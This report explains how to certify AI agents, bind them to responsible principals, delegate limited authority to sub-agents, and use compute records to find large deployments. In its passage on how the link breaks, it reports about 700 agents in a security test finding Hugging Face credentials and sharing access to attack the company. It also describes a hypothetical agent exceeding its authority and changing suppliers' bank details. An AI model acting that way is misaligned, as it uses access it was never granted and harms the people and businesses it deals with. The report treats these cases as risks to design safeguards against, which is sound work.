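# Certifying delegated AI agents and tracking compute to find large agent deployments

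## The problem: unknown agents in unknown numbers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting through tools and services, with little supervision. While a chatbot only answers its user, an agent can also book a flight, send an email or place an order. When an agent does business with a stranger, the stranger may want to know whom it is acting for, and a government may want to know how many such agents one party is running. For the first purpose, AI governance researchers have proposed certificates that agents present to those they deal with, and for the second, records of computing use that could reveal very large deployments.

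### A purchasing agent and its helpers

Suppose a furniture maker needs 4,000 hinges by the end of the month and has €6,000 to spend. Its purchasing office gives the job to an agent. The furniture maker is the principal, meaning the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. It subscribes to the agent through a software company, the deployer, which runs the system and offers it to users. The deployer rents its machines from a cloud company, the compute provider. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and supplies the application (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*).

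The deployer serves many customers with the same product. The furniture maker uses one agent instance, a running copy with its own user, history, tools and memory. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare instances to the numbered processes on a computer, each of which is one run of a program. The distinction between product and instance matters to anyone deciding how to treat an agent, because one instance may have authority to spend €6,000 and another instance of the same product may have none. A single chip can handle requests from several instances in one batch, so the number of machines does not show how many agents are running.

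The purchasing agent now splits up the job, starting one sub-agent to search suppliers' catalogues and another to ask shops for quotes. Each sub-agent can malfunction or be compromised by an attack on its own, and anyone who wants to halt the purchase may have to halt the sub-agents too. But when *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) by Chan, Ezell and colleagues, which both proposals build on, was published, there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent.

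One of the sub-agents asks an online shop for 4,000 hinges at €1.40 each on behalf of the furniture maker, with payment in thirty days. The shop cannot tell from the message whether the furniture maker is involved. Even if it is, the furniture maker may never have allowed its agent to buy on credit, or the agent may never have passed that permission on to the sub-agent. If the shop ships the hinges and the furniture maker disowns the order, the shop may bear the loss.

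Now suppose the shop receives 900 similar requests the same morning, each asking it to reserve stock. They may come from 900 workshops, or from one reseller using 900 instances to try to corner the supply of hinges. The messages would look the same in either case.

So the shop needs to find out whose agent this is, what authority it has, and how many such agents one party is running. Fraudsters already exploit businesses that can't tell how many accounts one party controls. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which one person generated synthetic music, set up multiple fake accounts to stream it, and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars.

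### What anyone knows about the numbers

Microsoft publishes one of the few hard counts. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2026 that Agent 365, which companies use to register and control their agents, had over 50 million agents, up 30% in a quarter, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. The July figure was nearly 40 million across tens of thousands of companies, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. Both figures count entries in one vendor's register, so they don't measure how many of the agents were running at any moment, in how many copies, or how many agents no one registered.

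Agents unknown to the organizations running them seem to be common. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82% of enterprises had agents they did not know about (The Paypers, *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*). Token Security, which has an interest in the result, commissioned the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

Counting agents from the outside works no better. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, put automated clients at 57.5% of page requests in June 2026, but *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paying websites that agents visit, notes that this figure does not separate AI agents from other bots. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes a much smaller measurement, in which researchers left a site open to passing traffic from January to May 2026. They found search crawlers,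 scrapers and security scanners, but no clear match with any of the interactive web agents they had studied. The researchers expected this, because such passive traffic consists mainly of indexing and scanning bots, and traffic connected with language models comes more often from crawlers gathering training data than from interactive agents.

### Signatures, certificates and access tokens

Most answers to the question of authority start from the public-key signature. The furniture maker generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares. To sign an order *m*, its software computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns "valid" or "invalid". Producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible, and if someone changes the price in the signed order from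 €1.40 to €1.10, the check fails. A valid signature therefore establishes that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly this order, but not who that holder is.

A certificate closes that gap. A certifier confirms that the public key belongs to the furniture maker and signs a statement saying so with its own private key, usually with an expiry date. The shop, called the relying party, decides what to allow based on the certificate, and needs to know and trust only the certifier's public key. Because anyone can copy a certificate, the shop also asks the agent to sign a fresh random number, which a thief can't do without the matching private key.

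People tend to assume that certificates confirm more than they do. The certificate behind the padlock in a web browser confirms control of a domain name, which a criminal can also have. A certificate records facts as the certifier found them when it checked. If the furniture maker withdraws its agent's spending authority the next morning, the old certificate still passes the signature check. The shop will keep accepting it until it expires, or until the certifier revokes it (cancels it early) and the shop learns of the revocation.

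The certifier may also have done its work badly. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe (later TrustARC), which certified websites' privacy policies, often without running any checks. One analysis found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. They add that agents pose their own difficulty, because nobody can yet give meaningful general guarantees about how they will behave. A certifier can check who pays for an agent far more easily than whether the agent will ever break a safety rule.

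In practice, many agents use something simpler: an access token, which is a short-lived credential that a program shows to a service. An employee clicks "allow", the service issues the token, and the program can then read the employee's email or place orders in the employee's name. This is convenient, but it makes the agent hard to distinguish from the employee. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes data that the security firm Nudge Security gathered from its customers. Agents often ran with the permissions of whoever had set them up, and the company's logs then showed the employee instead of the agent. The permission behind an access token can also remain in place long after the token is last used. In the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025, attackers stole access tokens that customers had granted to an AI chat tool and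 used them to pull data from hundreds of companies.

Access tokens also have a narrower reach than certificates, because each belongs to one service. Chan and colleagues point out that an access token issued under OAuth, the usual standard, cannot link an agent's activity at one shop with its activity at another, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Firms also lack such links within their own systems. Only 12.5% of the more than 380 professionals surveyed by the security company Salt could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*.

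### Evidence from the machines

Unlike signatures and certificates, which concern parties and their claims, attestation shows which program a machine has loaded. The machine contains a chip with a private key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. When the machine loads a program, trusted hardware computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with that key. The fingerprint changes if even one character of the code changes. A distant party can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.

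Attestation is strong evidence of what software is running but fairly weak evidence of what an agent will do. Two instances of the same software behave differently if they have different instructions, tools or memories. If the purchasing agent is a thin program that queries a language model in someone else's data centre, attesting the machine that runs the program covers only the program, not the model.

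Computation also provides evidence of how many agents are running. Training compute is the computation a developer uses to produce a model. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model afterwards, and it grows with every token (roughly a short word or part of one) that the model reads or writes. A sub-agent that goes through forty hinge catalogues uses inference compute on every page, and ten thousand sub-agents doing the same work use roughly ten thousand times as much. A record of training compute covers only how the model was produced, so estimating the number of agents running later requires data on inference compute, along with assumptions about how fast and how constantly each agent works.

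### Where the two proposals come from

*Visibility into AI Agents* first appeared in January 2024, when agents often failed at simple tasks. The paper argues for visibility, meaning information about who uses AI agents and where, why and how they use them, and examines three kinds of measure to increase it.

Agent identifiers mark an agent's outputs so that others can tell that an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. An identifier might be a watermark on a picture, or an extra line in the header of a request to a shop's software. It can point to an "agent card" with details such as test results for the underlying model, the permissions of this instance, and the names of its user and deployer. In the paper's example, a regulator hears of an agent running financial scams, matches the identifier on the transactions to a card, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.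 An identifier is of little use for this if anyone can type it in, so Chan and colleagues suggested that independent bodies might have to certify identifiers, as certificate authorities do for websites, and the idea of certifying agents grew from that suggestion.

In real-time monitoring, software watches an agent's activity as it happens and can interrupt it. This suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a forbidden tool, and does not require storing the conversation, which matters to business customers with secrets. The software can also monitor many agents together. This matters because thousands of agents moving money quickly at once would overload a market, though one agent doing so may be harmless. One proposal is to flag agents that start many sub-agents or use a lot of compute.

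Activity logs let an investigator trace a harm back to its cause, and they can reveal problems that no one could spot at the time. For instance, a slight bias in an agent that hires staff may show only across many companies and over years. More detailed logs also expose more about the user.

All of this is easy for a deployer because it runs the agent and can already see all the agent's inputs and outputs. The paper therefore focused mostly on deployers. It argued that they probably accounted for a substantial share of agent activity, since the most capable models were available only through them and most users would find a hosted service more convenient than running their own.

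But the reseller with 900 instances does not need a deployer. He can download a publicly released model and run it on rented servers or his own. He can also combine systems from several deployers, so that none of them sees enough activity to be concerned. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious user might do this to avoid detection. The legitimate market for downloadable models is also growing. Mint reports that Microsoft's revenue from open-source models on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, rose tenfold in a year. Models on Foundry still have a host who could keep records. Stein and colleagues consider privately owned hardware the real difficulty, because the hosts would be small and scattered and no one could collect usage data at scale.

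Without a deployer, tool providers and compute providers can still withhold their services. Shops, banks and other tool providers can refuse agents that carry no identifier. A capable agent can get around this by using the ordinary website and passing for a human customer, although the paper suggested that many users would prefer the official software interface because it is easier. Vast numbers of agents need a lot of hardware, and renting it is often cheaper than owning it, so a large deployment is likely to run on a cloud company's machines. If the cloud company can recognise such a deployment as agents, it could ask the customer for proof that visibility measures are in place. The paper offered no method for recognising one, and it called for more research rather than immediate adoption.

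### Why certificates need compute records, and the reverse

A certificate system covers only the agents that present certificates. The hinge shop can learn from a certificate that this sub-agent acts for the furniture maker and may spend up to €6,000. The reseller's 900 instances have presented no certificates, so the system doesn't help the shop distinguish them from its human customers, almost none of whom currently present one either. If the shop turned away everyone without a certificate, it would lose most of its trade. Counting certificates also doesn't give the number of agents unless the certifier issues one to each instance and every instance uses it.

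The cloud company is in nearly the opposite position. It may notice that one customer's machines have been busy day and night for a month, whether or not any agent on them has ever shown a certificate. But it cannot tell from that whether the machines are being used to buy hinges, answer patients' questions or commit fraud, or whether a principal authorised a given purchase. Stein and colleagues include total inference volume among the figures that governments could request from companies that host models, and they list its coarseness as a drawback. The customer may well be the furniture maker's own deployer, with thousands of honest clients. The cloud company would have to ask to find out, and the customer could offer certificates as part of its answer.

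The two measures therefore work better together than either does alone, but some agents escape both. A swindler who runs three agents on an office computer uses too little compute for anyone to notice and will not volunteer a certificate. The shop has only its own defences against him, such as asking for payment in advance.

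## Linking an agent to a responsible person or organisation

If the hinge shop ships on credit and nobody pays, it needs a person or organisation to sue, because it cannot sue an agent. For such cases, Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to car registration, which links a number plate to a driver through a registry. A court could use the link as evidence that the agent placed the order on the furniture maker's behalf.

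The shop can use the link to find out whom to contact first, but the link doesn't settle who has to pay. If one employee set the agent up and a manager reviewed its orders, both of them and the company could share responsibility.

Binding an agent to a principal takes four steps: verifying who the principal is; choosing whether to identify the model, the product or something smaller; issuing the identifier; and recording which principal it belongs to.

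### Verifying the principal

The simplest check is an account login. If the furniture maker's buyer signs in at the shop with a Google account, Google gives the shop an account number and usually a name and email address. Google also learns that the buyer uses the shop. But anyone can open an account under an invented name, and Chan and colleagues warn that some services can trace an agent's actions only to a pseudonymous internet user.

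Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to go further and verify who a customer is, which for a company usually includes the people who own or control it. The furniture maker shows its documents to the bank, while the shop learns only that a payment arrived. An agent that pays from a bank account therefore leaves a trail to a verified customer. In the hinge order, though, payment comes thirty days later, when the goods may be gone. Cards leave a weaker trail. At a 2026 conference on authentication, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Frances Zelazny of Prove, which sells identity checks, replied that cards have no strong link to an identity, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

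A company can also present its own credential. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to tell companies apart. A public database lists the name and address behind each code, and the parent companies if the company reports them. With a verifiable LEI (vLEI), an accredited issuer checks the company and signs a credential for it. The company can then sign credentials for its staff, such as one confirming that someone is its head of purchasing. The shop can verify the whole chain without calling anyone. But the furniture maker reveals its name to every shop that asks for the credential, including shops from which it only wants a price. Small workshops often have no LEI, because regulators designed the code for financial markets.

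For individuals, a government digital wallet serves a similar purpose. The state verifies a citizen's identity once and puts signed facts about her, such as her name, address and date of birth, into an app on her phone. She chooses which facts to show. A self-employed carpenter could give the hinge shop her name and address without revealing her date of birth. The state already has these facts, but a well-designed wallet does not send it a record of where she shows them. The European Union's digital identity regulation of 2024 requires every member state to offer a digital wallet.

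Proofs of personhood disclose the least. Chan and colleagues mention them as a way to reveal only that a real person is responsible for an agent. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which an issuer gives each person at most one credential. One way to build this is to put a secret number *x* in the credential. At each service, the holder's software computes a pseudonym *p* = H(*x*, name of the service), where H is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The software also proves, without revealing *x*, that the issuer approved *x*. The same person always gets the same *p* at the hinge shop, so the shop would notice if all 900 requests came from one reseller. The reseller's *p* is different at another shop, so the two shops cannot match their records. A shop can therefore count people, but it doesn't learn the name it would need to sue someone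 who doesn't pay.

The timing of all these checks matters. Persona (2026), which also sells identity checks and so has an obvious interest in the claim, argues that someone must verify the principal at the moment of delegation, because every later step relies on that check. This seems right, since a login from last year proves little if its owner has since sold or lost the account.

### Choosing what to identify

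An identifier can belong to a model, a product, an instance, a session (one continuous stretch of an instance's work) or a single task. To see how much the choice matters, suppose the deployer has 2,000 customers, and each runs a purchasing agent and two sub-agents all year, making 6,000 instances in total. Each instance starts one session on each of its 250 working days a year and completes twenty tasks per session.

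| Unit | What an investigator can trace | Identifiers in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer, and faults that all copies of the model share | 1 |
| Product | The deployer | 1 |
| Instance | The customer, and which of its agents or sub-agents acted | 6,000 |
| Session | The instructions, tools and memory the instance had that day | 1.5 million |
| Task | The individual order, and the permission behind it | 30 million |

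With only a product identifier, the shop would have to ask the deployer which of 2,000 customers placed the order. An instance identifier links the order to the furniture maker and lets the deployer stop one faulty sub-agent while the others keep working. Session and task identifiers give more detail, but only if the deployer keeps logs to match them.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, and counts even a single chat session as an instance. It compares these IDs to aircraft tail numbers. A tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747, and an investigator can also use it to look up what is true of all 747s. In the later version by Chan and colleagues, an agent's ID contains at least a unique number for the instance, and a cryptographic scheme stops others from faking it. The ID could also contain certificates, or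 a system card, which is the developer's description of the system and its tests. A sub-agent's ID could point to the agent that created it, which an investigator would need if someone had split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and given each piece to a different sub-agent.

An internet address would be a poor substitute. It can change from one day to the next, and several users may share it.

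It is less clear whether an agent should keep the same identity across tasks. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or depend on the task. A deployer can do both by giving each task a new identifier and keeping a private record of which instance the task belonged to. Shops then can't use the identifiers to link the furniture maker's orders to one another, but an investigator with access to the deployer's records can. Assigning identifiers to anything much smaller than a task makes little sense. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could link single mouse clicks to agents, and suggest linking groups of actions instead.

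Operators can clone agents at scale, and each agent can exist for seconds or indefinitely, as the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, pointed out in a webinar covered by Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. If an operator copies an agent along with its private key, both copies can sign as the same agent and the shop can't tell them apart. To prevent this, the issuer can require a new key for every copy, or require that keys be kept in hardware that stops software from reading them.

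### Issuing identifiers inside a company

Companies already issue identities to their own programs, and the usual standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). It gives each running program, or "workload", a cryptographic identity. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and SPIRE, the software that implements it, as one way to identify agents.

If the deployer uses SPIRE for its purchasing agents, an administrator writes a rule, such as one that gives the name "purchasing/agent" to programs started from a certain software package on certain machines. When the agent starts, it requests its identity from a SPIRE helper on the same machine, without needing a password. The helper gets the calling program's details from the operating system and looks for a matching rule. If there is one, the SPIRE server signs a certificate for the agent. The certificate typically expires within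 hours, and the helper renews it automatically. The deployer's other programs can then check the certificate with the deployer's public key. The helper's check on the program, which SPIRE's documentation calls "workload attestation", often relies on the operating system alone, so it can be weaker than attestation rooted in a chip.

This works well within one company. The agent has no long-lived password to leak, and the deployer can see which program did what.

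SPIFFE does much less for the hinge shop. The deployer picks the names, and SPIFFE has no outside registry that ties them to legal entities. The shop would first need the deployer's public key from a source it trusts, which it usually can't get unless the two firms have a contract. Even then, it would learn only that a program called "purchasing/agent" at this deployer sent the order. All programs that fit the same rule get the same name, so the agents of 2,000 customers may share one. To make the name identify the furniture maker, the deployer has to create a separate name for each customer and connect it to a credential that outsiders recognise, such as a vLEI.

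### Recording the link and deciding who sees it

The record linking an agent to its principal needs the identifier, the agent's public key, the principal's verified identity, the dates the link began and ended, and the name of someone who answers for the agent. The deployer should keep this record after the agent has stopped, since the shop may not discover a problem until its invoice goes unpaid. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the report from a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, attended by more than 400 people, stresses detailed records of agents and identities.

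The easiest way to make the link available is to put the principal's name in the certificate, where everyone can read it. The deployer could also attach the name to the agent's messages as metadata, or hide it in the agent's output as a watermark. But Chan and colleagues note that others can remove metadata and may be able to remove watermarks. A principal may also have good reasons to stay unnamed, including commercial interests, safety and free expression.

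They therefore suggest a trusted intermediary that holds the principal's identity in escrow. The shop would see only a reference number and confirmation that the intermediary has verified the principal. If the furniture maker didn't pay, the shop would send the intermediary the signed order and the reference number. The intermediary could then release the name or, if its rules allowed, pass on the demand without revealing the name. Internet service providers do something similar when they identify a customer for a criminal investigation.

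An escrow that opens only on legal demand protects the principal best, but it may be too slow and expensive for ordinary trade. A shop might write off the €5,600 cost of the hinges rather than go to court for a name. If the intermediary releases names on a simple complaint, a competitor could invent a dispute to find out who is buying hinges. The intermediary's database would also attract thieves. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request an identity and under what conditions, and say it remains to be seen how anyone could provide this service for agents.

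### NIST's agent identity project

In the United States, the main public effort to settle these questions is at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations from commercially available products. It published the concept paper on 5 February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. Booth and colleagues asked how long identities should last, what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations, how to issue and revoke an agent's keys, and how to bind an agent to the human who approves its actions.

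The first project was to cover agents that companies run for themselves, for example to manage calendars, analyse security data or write and deploy software. The paper explicitly excluded external agents from untrusted sources, and the furniture maker's sub-agent appears to the hinge shop as one of these.

The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told the authentication conference that about 650 came by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments. He also said that standards are normally much more mature when his centre starts this kind of work.

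Respondents disagreed about what an agent's identity should be based on. Spruce Systems (2026), a software vendor, wanted every agent to have its own identifier and permissions, because asking a human to approve each new connection creates needless work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* proposed a chain of signed statements that leads back to a human identified by a pseudonym. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, two industry coalitions wanted a verifiable link between human and agent that never exposes the person's main credentials to the agent.

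They also disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh. Galluzzo said that the larger camp prefers to adapt them. Hushmesh, a security company, argued for starting afresh in a comment under a NIST blog post. It said that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the company that issued it, including all of that company's machines, administrators and keys. When agents from several companies work together, the shop has to trust all of those companies at once. Hushmesh stands to gain from this argument because it is developing an alternative, but the problem is real and SPIFFE doesn't solve it.

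That post, NIST's *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026), describes how people commonly share their passwords and other credentials with agents, or let agents work from their user accounts. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. For agents inside companies, it considers SPIFFE and OAuth a good starting point, along with newer standards such as WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), which builds on them.

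NIST has less to offer for consumers' agents. A shop has little or no control over how such an agent identifies itself, and if a customer has given the agent her password, the shop may not be able to tell the two apart. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes login standards, is looking at agent credentials that would be bound to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST also warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is the easy one. It has since decided to cover consumer uses as well as company ones.

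In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, and its cybersecurity centre outlined a demonstration with agents that help build and run software. On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a set of ten principles by Booth and three co-authors. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should step in when the stakes are high. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and they call for a record of its actions that it can't alter.

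NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The project is supposed to close that gap through demonstrations in company and consumer settings, and then a practice guide with example designs. Until then, the tenets are design goals, and companies cannot buy a tested product that satisfies all ten.

### How the link breaks

The most common failure is probably that an agent uses an employee's credentials, so the log shows the employee's name instead of the agent's. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that even someone who knows the employee uses an agent can't tell from such a log whether it acted on her behalf or took an unexpected route. NIST adds that an ordinary access token works for anyone who obtains it. Requiring proof of a matching private key, as with certificates, is a partial remedy because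 it makes a stolen token useless on its own.

Agents can also take credentials that nobody gave them. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was meant to be an isolated security test. Biometric Update reports that the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. If a log had recorded only whose credentials the agents used, investigators relying on it would have traced the attack to the wrong party.

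An agent can also be orphaned when its owner leaves the organisation. Suppose the furniture maker's buyer sets up the purchasing agent and resigns a year later. The company closes her account, but the agent has its own credential and keeps ordering hinges. The record still names her, but she can no longer stop the agent. Kantara lists orphaned agents among the main risks of agent identity, along with dormant credentials that attackers may find. The survey that found unknown agents in 82% of enterprises suggests that many companies would struggle even to list their agents.

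An agent may also never have had a recorded owner. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a hurried team runs on an existing shared account. Two weeks later, auditors find that it has placed orders beyond its authority and changed suppliers' bank details, and they can't easily reconstruct what happened.

Companies can prevent much of this by naming a post as well as a person, and by letting the agent's credential expire unless the current holder of the post renews it. They can also remove identities automatically when staff leave. Booth and colleagues suggest doing this with the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, an existing standard for creating, updating and deleting identities across many systems.

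A front company is harder to deal with because it can pass every check. A swindler registers a company, appoints a stranger as its director and obtains a bank account, perhaps even a vLEI. The hinge shop verifies the signatures and finds a real legal entity, but the company owns nothing. The LEI database may list a parent company, but it doesn't list the people who ultimately own a business. A bank does ask about those people in its KYC check, but the swindler can supply a stand-in, and the shop normally doesn't see the bank's file. Verifying a company's name also doesn't show whether the company can pay, so the shop may still want a credit check or a deposit.

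Lastly, one person may control many identities, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The reseller who wants to corner the supply of hinges can open 900 email accounts for almost nothing. Registering 900 companies would cost him far more, and each registration would leave a record. If the shop asks for proof of personhood, he needs credentials from 900 people, which he may be able to borrow. At €10 each, they would cost him €9,000, so he would have to expect to earn more than that from the hinges. Having several issuers makes this easier, because one person can get a credential from each unless the issuers compare their lists.

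The shop also can't just limit each person to one agent. A large manufacturer may have good reasons to send fifty agents in a morning, and a limit designed to stop the reseller would stop the manufacturer too. The shop would probably need separate limits for individuals and organisations, which would give the reseller a reason to register a company.

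## Granting authority and proving the chain of delegation

If an agent is linked to the furniture maker, a shop knows whom to contact about an order, but not whether the furniture maker authorised it. Suppose the purchasing manager needs drawer runners and handles for a batch of wardrobes. At 14:00 she authorises the purchasing agent to spend up to €5,000 until 18:00. The agent starts one sub-agent to buy the runners and another to buy the handles. For now, assume both shops sell through the same online marketplace, where the manager has an account.

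### Impersonation and delegation

The manager could give the agent her marketplace password. The agent would then impersonate her, and the marketplace would treat the agent's actions as hers. An access token has the same effect if it names only her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, defines impersonation as having another party's rights and being indistinguishable from that party. An impersonation token can still be limited, for example to a single use or one hour, but the marketplace's records will name only the manager.

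Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the access token names both parties. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard, argues that such "on-behalf-of" tokens should replace impersonation. The purchasing agent's token would contain these fields:

| Field | What it records | The purchasing agent's token |
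|---|---|---|
| Subject | The party whose authority the agent is using | Purchasing manager |
| Actor | The party that is acting | Purchasing agent |
| Scope | The permitted actions | Place orders, up to €5,000 in total |
| Audience | The services that may accept the token | The marketplace |
| Expiry | The time when the token stops working | 18:00 |

The spending limit takes extra work. In OAuth, a scope is a list of short words such as "orders" or "profile", and each service decides what its words mean. No standard word means "up to €5,000 in total", so the marketplace has to define a field for the amount. A later extension, Rich Authorization Requests, provides a structured place for such details.

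The agent gets the token in the table through an exchange. When the manager approves the job, the marketplace's authorisation server, which issues its access tokens, creates a first token that represents her. This token can also name the purchasing agent as allowed to act for her. The agent sends the first token to the server with a second token that proves the agent's own identity, and asks for permission to place orders. The server checks both tokens against its rules and returns the new token.

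If the agent leaves out proof of its own identity, the server can only issue an impersonation token. Even if the agent sends proof of both parties' identities, the standard lets the server decide whether to name both in the new token. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the server doesn't check who is asking, a thief can trade one stolen token for others.

Ordinary OAuth omits the second token because its designers built it for a simpler case, in which a person at a screen lets one program use one service. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, concludes that developers who apply unmodified OAuth to agents get either impersonation or long-lived keys that permit far too much.

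### Three credentials that a shop checks together

With token exchange, the shop relies on the authorisation server to confirm that the manager agreed. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose that the manager sign the grant herself. Their design has three credentials.

The user's ID token, *U*, is the one that people already get when they log in with an account from an identity provider such as Google. It contains the provider's signed statement of who the manager is. The agent-ID token, *A*, identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The delegation token, *D*, joins the two:

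*D* = Sign(manager's private key, [H(*U*), H(*A*), limits, expiry])

H computes a short fingerprint of each token. To set up the delegation, the manager logs in to her identity provider, registers the agent there and signs *D*. The agent's supplier could handle the registration in the background when she creates the agent. Few people keep their own signing key, so a wallet app or the identity provider would probably have to store hers.

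When the handle shop receives an order, it first checks that *U* and *A* are valid and that it trusts the provider behind them. It then verifies the manager's signature on *D*, computes the fingerprints of *U* and *A*, and compares them with the two in *D*. Finally, it checks the time and compares the order with the limits.

The fingerprints stop anyone from mixing tokens. If a swindler copies the manager's ID token and presents it with a genuine agent-ID token for his own agent, the shop refuses the order, because the manager never signed a delegation token with that pair of fingerprints. If he copies all three tokens, the fingerprints match, so the shop has to ask the agent to sign a fresh random number, as with any certificate.

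South and colleagues acknowledge some drawbacks. The manager may have to sign in separately for each service her agent uses, much as people do when they set up a new email program. The identity provider can also see which shops the agent visits and build a profile of the furniture maker's purchasing. Verifiable credentials, a signed format that a holder can present without going through the provider each time, would reveal less. But developers would have to rebuild functions that OpenID Connect already has, such as renewing and cancelling tokens, so South and colleagues expect most systems to combine the two.

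A signed grant could also matter in court. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the furniture maker may have to pay for an order it never allowed if the shop reasonably believed that the agent had permission. South and colleagues say it is unclear how this doctrine will apply to AI agents, and they expect verifiable grants to make it less necessary. A grant with a visible limit might protect the furniture maker, since a shop that accepted a €7,000 order against a €5,000 limit would have trouble showing that its belief was reasonable.

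### From instructions to limits

The manager will probably give her instructions in ordinary language, such as "get runners and handles for the wardrobes, but nothing from the firm that sent us the bent ones". The marketplace's software can't enforce that sentence. South and colleagues suggest having a language model translate it into exact rules about which shops and accounts the agent may use and how much it may spend, which the manager then approves. Conventional software can enforce these rules even if someone tricks the agent.

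The translation is a weak point. The manager may miss a mistake, especially in a long list of rules, and an attacker may trick the translating model into writing an overly permissive rule. Rules about shops and amounts also can't fully express a task, so an agent can obey all of them and still buy runners that don't fit the wardrobes.

Asking the manager to approve every step isn't a good alternative. In his paper for the OpenID Foundation, South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds. Anyone asked to approve them all would soon stop reading them. He recommends setting limits in advance and asking for approval only when an action is unusual or risky. If the manager is away from her desk, a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication can send the request to her phone while the agent does other work.

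### Passing part of the authority to sub-agents

The purchasing agent now asks the marketplace's server for a token for each sub-agent:

| Field | Runner sub-agent | Handle sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Purchasing manager | Purchasing manager |
| Current actor | Runner sub-agent | Handle sub-agent |
| Earlier actor | Purchasing agent | Purchasing agent |
| Scope | Order drawer runners, up to €5,000 | Order handles, up to €5,000 |
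| Audience | Runner shop | Handle shop |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 18:00 |

Giving both sub-agents the same token would be riskier, because a token with several scopes and audiences permits every listed action at every listed shop. The handle sub-agent could then also order runners.

Each token should permit no more than the one before it. If grant *i* leads to grant *i* + 1, then

scope(*i* + 1) ⊆ scope(*i*), limit(*i* + 1) ≤ limit(*i*), expiry(*i* + 1) ≤ expiry(*i*).

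Both sub-agents' tokens satisfy this rule. Token exchange leaves enforcement to the authorisation server. This gives the marketplace one place to set policy, but every new sub-agent has to wait for the server. The exchange also doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one. If the manager cancels the purchasing agent's token at 15:00, the sub-agents' tokens may keep working until 18:00.

Jones and colleagues make the "earlier actor" field purely informational, so a shop must base its decision on the current actor and the token's main fields. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal by Subramanya Nagabhushanaradhya, would instead require the system to validate the entire chain and ensure that permissions never grow from one step to the next. The second approach seems safer when several companies issue tokens, because one poorly run server could otherwise widen the authority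 without the shop noticing.

**Chains of verifiable credentials** let the shop do this checking itself. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, keeps the statement of who someone is separate from a "Delegation Grant", which records what one party lets another do. The manager signs a grant for the purchasing agent, and the agent signs a smaller one for the handle sub-agent. The shop then computes

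Verify(*C*, *π*, *Δ*, *P*, *S*) → true or false,

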